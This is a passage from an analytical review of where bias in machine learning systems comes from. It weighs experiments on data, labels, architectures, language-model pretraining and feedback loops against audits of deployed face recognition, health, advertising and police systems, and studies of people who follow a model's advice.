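These models can disprove general claims. The k-means example shows that accurate data don't guarantee fair results, and the urn shows that accurate new records may never correct old ones. But the models show only what can happen, not how often it does, so they can't establish whether data are the main source of bias in deployed systems.

Researchers can't always tell from a dataset which model applies to it. In Blum and Stangl's problem, the records describe 40 of the 100 strong applicants in group B as qualified. The records would look the same whether all 100 are qualified and the raters were prejudiced, or only 40 are qualified and the raters were right. The equal-opportunity constraint would correct 60 unfair ratings in the first case but approve 60 unqualified people in the second.

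Different models of where bias comes from can imply opposite remedies. Suppose a bank's loan officers were prejudiced against group B. If they recorded some of the group's repaid loans as defaults, a predictor trained on the records would probably underestimate group B's likelihood of repaying. If the records were correct but the officers lent only to the group's most promising applicants, the predictor would probably overestimate that likelihood.

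To find out, the bank would need evidence from outside its usual process. It could check a sample of the repayment records against account statements, or approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. A police department could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas. Such data are harder to collect than more of the usual records, because the bank must accept some losses and the police must sometimes patrol where they expect little crime.

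## Experiments that vary the data, the model or the developer

In an experiment on bias, researchers vary one possible cause, keep the others fixed and measure how the gap between groups changes. They have tested training samples, labels, network designs, stages of training and the instructions given to developers. Faulty data had large effects in several of these experiments, but the fault responsible was often not a shortage of examples.

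### A trial with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, made the most direct attempt to compare biased data with biased developers. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers each to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the biographical details on a job application. Most were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers. The bootcamp participants averaged 1.2 years of work experience and the freelancers 3.9.

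The data came from an OECD survey in which adults take a standardised numeracy test. Each engineer trained a program on a sample of these adults and used it to predict scores for 20,000 others. The researchers had the real scores, so they could see whether a program underestimated women's scores. They also collected predictions for pairs of applications that were identical except for gender.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The control group received a sample with a realistic selection problem. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe it in the trial's public registration, *Biased Programmers?*, as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A second group received a representative sample. The other two groups worked with the control group's sample but also got help. The researchers also randomly varied the rewards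 within every group. For the students, this meant a higher or lower accuracy threshold for passing and more or less extra credit for improvement.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Less bias, with about a third of the benefit coming through engineers' extra effort |
| A reminder that the data might be biased | Better accuracy, mainly through lower variance and not through less bias |
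| The reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting selection problems | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder |
| Stronger rewards | A larger effect on engineers with representative data |

Cowgill and colleagues conclude that biased training data cause most biased predictions. Their four-page workshop summary gives the direction of these effects but a size for only one. Engineers with the representative sample worked longer on their programs, apparently because an extra hour achieved more with good data, and this additional work accounted for one-third of the benefit of better data. A manager who improved the data but allowed no more time for the project might therefore get only part of that benefit.

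The evidence against the "biased programmers" explanation is weaker. The researchers found no sign that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. However, nobody can randomly assign an engineer's sex or attitudes, and only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino. If all the engineers shared a blind spot, comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

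Engineers of the same sex, especially men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging two men's predictions therefore cancelled fewer errors than averaging a man's and a woman's. A mixed team could produce more accurate predictions even though its members' programs were equally biased.

The trial also can't measure how often developers choose the wrong outcome to predict, because every engineer predicted the same one, a test score that the researchers treated as correct. Engineers in a company might have to choose between predicting job performance, managers' ratings and past hiring decisions, and Rambachan and Roth's hiring model shows how much that choice can matter.

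The trial also included fewer professionals than the 200 freelancers Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had intended to hire. They call the trial preregistered, although they first registered it on May 20, 2019, which was 17 days after its listed start. They warn that many of the results may be specific to this setting.

### Missing people and wrong labels

The engineers who did better had a more representative sample, which is different from having more data. Suppose five women score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 in maths. If two of them drop out at random, the average of the remaining three will usually stay near 60. If the two highest scorers drop out, the average falls to 50, and a model trained on the remaining scores will underestimate women's maths ability. Recruiting more women would not correct this error if the highest scorers still dropped out.

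Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the effect of people missing at random from the training data with the effect of wrong labels. They used five tabular datasets and two medical imaging datasets. From each training set they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group. In separate runs they kept everyone but changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They did not change the test data, so a model trained without any women was still tested on women.

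They trained logistic regression, random forests and support vector classifiers on the tabular data, and one neural network on each set of images. They repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives average results for logistic regression and the image networks. The gap is the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, in percentage points, so a gap of zero means equal opportunity.

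| Dataset and groups compared | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels changed | All favourable labels changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
| Adult: married, unmarried | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS: white, Black | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime: white, other | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
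| Folktables (employment): white, other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German Credit: over 25, 25 or younger | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest images: men, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images: light, dark | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

Removing 80% of the group did not change the gap significantly in any of the eight comparisons. Removing the whole group widened it significantly in two and reduced it in one. Changing only a fifth of the favourable labels widened the gap significantly in four comparisons, and changing all of them did so in six.

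Leaving people out of the data may have had little effect because the variables relate to the outcome in much the same way in both groups, so a model can learn from one group what it needs to know about the other. Where the groups differ somewhat, a fifth of a large group may still be enough to learn from. The gap between married and unmarried people even narrowed when the unmarried were absent, probably because the model could no longer learn that few of them had high incomes.

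Wrong labels did the most damage where the other variables revealed who belonged to the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of these proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute. The last column gives that model's score, which is the chance that it correctly ranks a random member of one group against a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. A model with strong proxies can reproduce the labelling errors for the disadvantaged group alone, but one with weak proxies can't tell the groups apart well, so it applies the same errors to everyone. In Folktables, the true positive rate fell in both groups, so the gap between them stayed small.

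To check this explanation, the researchers removed the variables most closely related to the protected attribute, one at a time. Wrong labels then widened the gap less in both datasets for which they plot the results.

They also combined the two faults. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the favourable labels changed, the gap was smaller when the whole disadvantaged group was left out of the training set than when it was included. A model trained without a group can't learn from that group's wrong labels. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that adding people without checking their labels can do more harm than good. But five of those six differences were no larger than their standard deviations. The exception was marital status, where exclusion narrowed the gap by 13 points, with a standard deviation of 6.

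Ceccon and colleagues argue from these results that fairness researchers overemphasise under-representation in training data. The argument also applies to practitioners, who habitually collect more data. An engineer whose model resembles those in the table would probably gain little from more records of a group that already has many, and could make things worse if their labels were biased. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled examples from disadvantaged groups mainly to test models. They also warn against using the findings as a general excuse for neglecting inclusion.

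The case against collecting data is weaker for other kinds of product. None of the seven datasets involves speech or face recognition, where groups can sound or look different and a model may learn less about one group from data on another. The captioning team whose system misidentified celebrities from some countries needed pictures of those celebrities. People are also seldom missing from real samples at random, as the sample in Cowgill's trial illustrates. Original data can also be unfair. The 36-point gap between married and unmarried people existed before the researchers changed anything, and it was larger than any effect they produced by removing people.

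### The same data with different models

An experimenter can also keep the dataset fixed and change the model. Hooker's argument that model design contributes to harm rested partly on experiments with compression and differential privacy. Developers compress a model by removing or simplifying parts of it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Average accuracy may hardly change, but the affected parts can be the ones that handle rare cases. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by capping each record's effect during training and adding random noise. This makes the model more likely to miss patterns in a small group than patterns that many records share. In both cases, a small group can lose more accuracy than a large one even though the data are the same.

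Every team that builds a neural network has to choose an architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, whereas compression and privacy protection are optional. Dooley and Dickerson (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, ran what they describe as the first automated search for fair architectures. They worked on face identification with two standard datasets, CelebA and VGGFace2. Some of the networks they found beat every other high-performance architecture and existing bias-reduction method they compared on accuracy and fairness combined, in that no competitor was better on one measure without being worse on the other.

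This result undermines the argument from LeCun's side of the 2020 dispute that changing the architecture should do little to reduce unfairness. Dooley and Dickerson go further and describe biases as "inherent to neural network architectures themselves", but their experiment doesn't establish this. They varied the architecture together with the settings that control training, so some of the benefit may come from the settings. A network also has no error rates until somebody trains and tests it on data, and an architecture that is fairer on one collection of faces might not be fairer on another.

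*Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024) separates these choices a little better. It describes a search over data processing, training procedure and architecture for recognising skin lesions. To compare architectures, the researchers gave all of them the same data processing and training procedure, and the ones from their search were fairer than conventional designs on several measures. They then kept four existing architectures and changed the training procedure, which also improved fairness but sometimes reduced accuracy. A team with a fixed set of skin images could therefore try changing the architecture or the training procedure before paying for new images.

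### Pretraining and later tuning in language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions and good responses. Bias in the finished model could come from either stage.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by exchanging fine-tuning data between models. They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Most are not social biases, but the list includes stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. For example, to test for anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning a figure of 74%. They converted the difference between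 the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where zero means no systematic bias.

Itzhak and colleagues used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instructions, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had used Flan. The experiment trained each model on each set from three random starting points, which gave 12 tuned models. Models tuned on the same instructions should have similar biases if the instructions caused them, while models with the same pretrained base should have similar biases if pretraining did.

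The pretrained base mattered more than the instructions. The researchers grouped the models by base, by instructions and at random, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. The score approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated and is near zero when they overlap. It was 0.104 for base, 0.028 for instructions and 0.014 for random grouping. An algorithm that sorted the models without data on their history put all but two of them with others of the same base. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in models that other people had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

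A score of 0.104 is still close to zero, so the groups overlapped a good deal. Chance also had a noticeable effect. When the researchers repeated OLMo's original tuning three times and averaged the results, the 32 bias scores had a correlation of only 0.49 with those of the published model. The correlation for T5 was 0.59. Part of the difference from the published models may arise because the researchers updated a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

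"Pretraining" also covers more than the pretraining data. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. The exchange shows that the base model influences biases more than the instructions do, but the reason could be its data, its design or both. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues ruled out because of the cost.

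Fine-tuning can still bring out a bias. One test measured how much a conclusion's believability affected models' judgements of valid arguments. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03, neither reliably different from zero. After their original tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions used to tune them, most models kept the direction associated with their base. So the bias became visible only after tuning, but the base largely determined its direction. A researcher would therefore attribute the bias to tuning if they compared models before and after it, but to the base if they compared tuned models with different bases.

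This suggests that a team building on another company's model may be able to change how strongly a bias appears with new instructions, but not remove the underlying tendency. But OLMo and T5 date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now tune models much more heavily. A separate experiment is needed to test whether the base model still influences bias more than the tuning does, especially for social biases.

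### Training on earlier models' output

A model's output can become training data when developers collect text or pictures from the internet or generate examples because real ones are scarce. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, call the resulting changes model-induced distribution shifts and report that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. As in the urn model of policing, the training data come to reflect the system's past behaviour as well as the world.

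Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran this loop with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which they used to train the model that wrote the next set. In one version, the model kept the opening of each human-written biography and wrote the rest, about half of the text. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The researchers also varied whether training continued from the latest model or restarted each time from the same earlier one.

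To test for bias, they gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession they took the difference between the true positive rates for men and women, then combined the differences:

gap = √[(1/28) × Σ (TPR_men − TPR_women)²]

Squaring each profession's gap prevents professions that favour men from cancelling out those that favour women. The table gives the gap in percentage points. A comparison model trained repeatedly on only the human biographies shows the effect of repeated training by itself.

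| Training text | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Human openings, restarted each round | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Whole biographies by the model, restarted each round | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human openings, continued | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
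| Whole biographies by the model, continued | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

With human text, the gap stayed level, but it grew in all four loops after one round. The models' scores on a general knowledge exam changed by less than two points in that round, so a team that watched only general performance could miss the problem. Some existing stereotypes became much stronger. With human openings and continued training, the gap between the model's recognition of female and male nurses grew from 9 to 43 points in favour of women.

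In the last row, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value, which doesn't fit the consistent amplification that Proskurina and colleagues describe. By the fifth round, the model's exam score was about 25%, the level expected from guessing, and it had also become worse at recognising professions. A model that guesses between two professions treats men and women equally, so the gap can shrink because the model has become less accurate.

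The researchers give one figure for each round without a margin of error, and the results for individual professions vary widely between rounds. In the loop with human openings and continued training, the gap for physicians went from 5 points to 44 and then to 12 in successive rounds. The contrast with human text is more convincing than any ranking of the four loops, but it covers only one very small model and one kind of text.

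Whether a feedback loop amplifies bias depends partly on how the model produces its output. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) considers an image-tagging model whose labelled pictures are later used as training data. Suppose women are the cooks in 70% of the kitchen pictures, and the model often can't see who is cooking. If it always gives the more likely answer, it will label nearly all of the unclear cooks as women, and the next dataset will be more skewed. If it instead answers "woman" 70% of the time, its labels will have about the same skew as the data it learned from. The paper found that loops were more stable when models reproduced the training distribution in this way, and when people labelled more of the new examples.

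A simplified calculation shows why the human share matters. Suppose a model always adds δ percentage points to the skew of its training data, and people label a share m of each new dataset without adding any. The model's excess skew eventually settles at

δ / m

If the model adds two points, the excess settles at four points when people label half of the data and at 20 when they label a tenth. The model itself contributes two points in both cases, and the rest comes from a loop in which each dataset inherits the previous model's errors.

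A team that can't find enough real examples may want to add synthetic ones. One of Holstein's interviewees, for instance, described a shortage of high-scoring essays by African American students. *Cyborg Data* (2025) tested mixtures of original and synthetic training data for automated essay scoring. Negative bias in the scores, relative to the original data, grew with the synthetic share for each demographic characteristic the researchers examined: gender, learning English, disability and economic background.

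### How the available alternatives determine the percentage

People who read that bias is "mostly" due to data may want to know the exact percentage. An experiment can supply one, but the figure depends on what else the experimenters were able to change. Suppose a team measures the gap in error rates between two groups under four combinations of data and training:

| | Ordinary training | Training with a fairness constraint |
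|---|---|---|
| Original data | 12 points | 6 points |
| Improved data | 4 points | 3 points |

Both changes together reduce the gap by nine points. If the team improves the data first, the data account for eight of the nine points, or 89%. If it adds the constraint first, the gap falls by six points, and better data remove only three more, or 33%. Both calculations use the same measurements, but the effects of the two changes overlap, and each calculation attributes the overlap to whichever change comes first. Averaging the two orders gives the data 61%, but this is a convention for dividing the reduction and does not identify the cause.

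A team that tried only ordinary training would not have the results in the right-hand column. It would find that better data removed two-thirds of the original gap and might conclude that the remaining third was unavoidable. Adding a better architecture to the table could change the shares again.

The results also depend on the strength of each change. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, label bias looked far more important when they changed every favourable label than when they changed a fifth of them. The experiments show how much damage each level of label error does, but to estimate the harm from label bias in a hospital, someone would also have to measure how many of its labels are wrong.

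In Cowgill's trial, even a clean comparison of two datasets included a change in developers' behaviour, because engineers with better data worked harder. The whole benefit can be attributed to the data, since that is what the researchers changed, but a third of it came through the engineers' extra effort.

An experiment also cannot measure how much bias comes from a cause it leaves out. In these experiments, no recruiter, doctor or judge used a model's prediction to decide about a real person, so user-side bias could not account for any of the results.

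## Studies of deployed systems and their users

Researchers have audited finished products by comparing their outputs across groups, and have run experiments on people who use a model's advice. Outside auditors rarely see a product's training data, so in most audits they can measure a gap between groups better than they can explain it.

### Face analysis before and after an audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in the IJB-A benchmark, too few for a useful comparison. The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into "lighter" and "darker".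 Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each service misclassified in spring 2017.

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

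Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women but almost no darker-skinned men. Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have understated the problem.

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could have caused part of the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at only the South African portraits, which were consistent and high-resolution. These showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The pattern was the same. In this group, Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

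Buolamwini and Gebru suggested, as a possible cause, that darker skin might go together with face shapes or gendered styles that were rare in the training data, but none of the companies had disclosed those data. Each company had also chosen a cut-off for labelling a face female, and a different cut-off would have moved some errors from one sex to the other. The audit therefore established algorithm-to-user bias but could not determine how much of it began in the data.

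A follow-up audit published in 2019 repeated the test on the services as they stood in August 2018. The gap between the best and worst group had fallen from 21 percentage points to 2 for Microsoft, from 34 to 4 for Face++ and from 34 to 17 for IBM. Their overall error had also fallen. Of the two companies the first audit hadn't covered, Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%, and neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The comparison suggests that public criticism had pushed the three companies named in the first audit to improve, although Amazon's and Kairos's progress is unknown because nobody had tested them earlier.

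Publicity can't explain all of IBM's improvement. *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, an MIT Media Lab article from shortly before the first audit's presentation in February 2018, quotes an IBM architect who said the company had been working on its new model for eight or nine months. The auditors had sent IBM their results only in December 2017.

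The companies attributed much of the improvement to data. In June 2018 Microsoft wrote that AI technologies are "only as good as the data used to train them", but it listed an improved classifier alongside its larger training set and new data collection. IBM's architect likewise mentioned half a million balanced images and a different neural network. Since each company changed its data and its model together, the contribution of each change can't be determined from the before-and-after figures. Only the companies could have separated the two effects, by training the old model on the new images.

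Part of the apparent improvement also depended on the measurement method. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the auditors measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99%.

Experiments with open datasets give reason to doubt that balancing the training pictures by sex is enough to equalise accuracy, at least for face recognition, where a system decides whether two pictures show the same person. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained a network 42 times, using two datasets, three training objectives and seven ratios of men to women. Training on equal numbers of pictures of men and women did not make the network equally accurate for both. The gap was smallest when the training set contained more pictures of men than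 of women, but that ratio did not give the highest accuracy for either sex.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) suggests that the gap between men and women comes from the test pictures, because hair affects how much of a picture shows the face. When the researchers chose test pictures in which men's and women's faces filled similar amounts of the image, the gap largely disappeared. Training a matcher on balanced data brought no consistent improvement, so collecting more pictures of women could be the wrong remedy.

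These results don't apply directly to *Gender Shades*, which tested systems that guess a person's sex. That is a different task, and the experiments compared men with women, not darker-skinned women with everyone else. Better data probably helped the three companies, but how much is unknown.

Progress on one task is also weak evidence of progress on another. In 2019 NIST reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. When they checked whether two pictures matched, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that demographic differences persist in NIST's recent results.

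### A health algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm whose scores an American hospital used to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex medical needs. The researchers obtained the algorithm's inputs and scores, together with patients' later costs and health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients.

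The hospital automatically considered anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of selection, the Black share of this group would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted medical costs, which its developer used as a proxy for medical need, and did not use race as an input. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm learned this difference and gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

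Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, which the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. Checking the scores against costs would therefore not have revealed the bias. The researchers found it only when they compared the scores with a separate measure of health.

They then tested the cause by training new models on the same patients' records and changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%.

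This is much stronger evidence about a cause than the face audits provide, because the patients and available variables stayed the same. But it comes from one hospital. The number of recorded illnesses is also a proxy for need, and patients who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If undiagnosed illness is more common among Black patients, the true gap in need was larger than the study found.

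### One fault with several names

The survey by Mehrabi and colleagues would classify using cost as a measure of need as measurement bias, one of its data-to-algorithm biases. Ueda, Kakinuma and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review for doctors, classify the same case as algorithmic bias and attribute it mainly to the algorithm's design. They call it "label bias" but define it as a fault that can occur even when the data are representative.

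Both classifications are defensible. The problem can be seen as a fault in the data because the cost records were a poor measure of illness. But the records were a good measure of spending, and they became misleading only when a developer chose them as the target for a system meant to find sick people.

The case also fits the third arrow, because unequal access to care had shaped the records before anyone trained a model. If the developer had sold the product only as a forecast of spending, the fault would be the hospital's use of it to judge need, which Suresh and Guttag would call deployment bias.

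The choice of name matters because each suggests a different remedy:

| What a team calls the fault | What it might try | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Add records of Black patients | Little, because the new records would show the same lower spending |
| Measurement bias | Replace cost with a measure of illness | Large, as the retrained models showed |
| Algorithmic bias | Add a fairness constraint | More Black patients in the programme, but still those with the highest predicted costs |
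| Historical bias | Improve access to care | Potentially large but slow, and outside the developer's control |

A team that said only "the data are biased" could choose any of the first three rows or the last. Ueda and colleagues' review illustrates the risk. They blame the algorithm's design, but in their advice on remedies they cite the same study to support collecting diverse and representative data. Including more diverse patients would not have corrected the model, because it would still have predicted their costs.

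A short description of the fault is more useful than calling it data bias, algorithmic bias or user-side bias. If the description is "The model predicts spending, and the hospital uses it to judge illness", an engineer knows which variable to replace and a hospital manager knows what to ask the supplier.

### Job advertisements and the price of attention

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, placed a Facebook advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, targeting men and women alike in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it, a disparity that came from neither a shortage of examples nor a bad proxy.

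Women who saw the advertisement were more likely to click on it than men, which counts against the idea that the delivery system had learned that women ignored such advertisements. The gap was also no larger in countries where fewer women work or study, as it should have been if the system had learned from local prejudice.

The best explanation was price. Companies bid for each chance to show someone an advertisement, and they pay more to reach women, whom retailers value as customers. Suppose a job advertiser offers 20 cents a click, while shops offer 25 cents for a woman's click and 15 cents for a man's. The job advertiser is outbid for women, so its advertisement goes to men. A delivery system that simply looks for the cheapest audience will produce this result even if no one involved has any view about women in engineering.

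This result supports the arrow from algorithm to user. A fairer training set would not change what shops are willing to pay, but a rule requiring balanced delivery could narrow the gap at some extra cost to the advertiser. The disparity came from the rule that the system applied to the bids. The bids could be counted as data because they are an input, but they were accurate, as were the names in the alphabetical waiting list that Stinson describes.

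Lambrecht and Tucker could not inspect Facebook's software, so they inferred the role of price from delivery figures and what advertisers pay. They also tested only one advertisement. An employer who ran it would probably not have noticed anything wrong, because the campaign met its budget and produced clicks.

### People who follow a model's advice

In all three audits, the researchers measured what a system produced. Other researchers have given people a model's output and measured what they decided.

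In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online participants to predict how likely real American defendants were to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but they still did worse than the score alone. Participants also could not judge well how accurate the score or their own predictions were.

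People also used the same information differently for Black and white defendants. When the score was higher than they would have guessed unaided, it raised their estimates about a quarter more for Black defendants than for white ones. Decisions could therefore still be unequal even if a developer made the scores equally accurate for both groups.

In a second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make decisions as well as predictions. Seeing a score made participants give more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain, and this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. Participants in both studies were members of the public. Judges have training and experience, but they also have heavy workloads and may worry more about releasing someone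 who then commits a crime.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI system, across 1,526 hiring scenarios. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose candidates of different ethnic groups at similar rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status by 13%.

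Because the candidates were equally qualified, the influence of the advice is easy to see but may be exaggerated. Participants had no good reason to prefer one candidate, so they lost nothing by following the system. A recruiter who is responsible for the people hired and can see real differences between them might resist the advice more. Professional experience doesn't remove the problem, however. Ueda and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI advice made radiologists at every level of expertise worse at reading mammograms, and inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow it.

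*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) examines whether such influence accumulates, using experiments with a total of 1,401 people. In one experiment, participants decided whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The sets were evenly divided, but the first group answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as sad 65% of the time. New participants who saw the network's outputs began to answer "sad" about 56% of the time, although they had shown no such tendency before.

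Seeing other people's answers had no comparable effect. The network had turned a slight human tendency into a strong and consistent one, which was easier for new participants to learn. In another experiment, participants looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, most of whom were white men. Afterwards they chose a white man as the likely financial manager in 38% of cases, up from 32%.

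These experiments connect all three arrows, because human answers trained a model whose outputs changed later human answers. But they were short, and they cannot show how long the effect lasts or how strong it is among people who get information from many sources. An accurate system improved participants' judgement in the same kind of task, so interaction with AI does not always make people more biased.

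### When removing a protected attribute doesn't help

A user's existing beliefs can also undo a change that developers make to improve fairness. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a person who combines a prediction with an earlier, mistaken belief about two groups.

Suppose a manager thinks that women average 50 on a maths test and men 60, when both average 56. A prediction that ignores sex gives the manager the overall average of 56, one point more than the 55 the manager expected. A manager who is equally unsure about both groups will raise both estimates by a point, to 51 and 61, which leaves the ten-point gap unchanged. Separate averages for women and men, each 56, would correct the gap if they came from a large sample.

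Excluding sex from the software's inputs would remove any difference in decisions between otherwise identical men and women if the software decided alone. When a biased person makes the final decision, excluding sex may not reduce the disparity, and Gillis and colleagues prove that under some conditions it increases it.

In one experiment, participants estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, sex and education. They also saw the average score of similar people, calculated either for both sexes together or for each separately. Participants who saw the combined average gave women lower estimates than men overall, although women had scored higher. With separate averages, the difference between estimates for women and men was indistinguishable from zero.

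Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary. Participants also seem not to have rated women lower than men of the same age and education. They apparently misunderstood how education and age relate to maths ability among women. An employer might still have legal or ethical reasons to keep sex out of a prediction, so the experiment doesn't settle what employers should do. But it does mean testing the prediction alone can give the wrong answer about which version leads to fairer decisions.

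### Facial recognition in British police forces

Recent disclosures about British policing provide some evidence about real users, which is harder to find than laboratory evidence. Police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. The software returns possible matches above a confidence threshold.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that facial recognition tests by the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute, found false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. These rates depend on the threshold for declaring a match, and the authorities have refused to disclose the current threshold.

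Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. Their national council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At around 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 possible matches to 3,500.

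The training data and the model stayed the same, but the bias shrank and then returned as a customer changed one setting. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the police had a reason to want them back, but women, Black people and people aged 40 or under bore more of the risk of a false match.

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, has bought a replacement. A spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm had no statistically significant bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests describes it more carefully, as one that "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". Its fairness in practice will therefore depend again on the setting the police choose.

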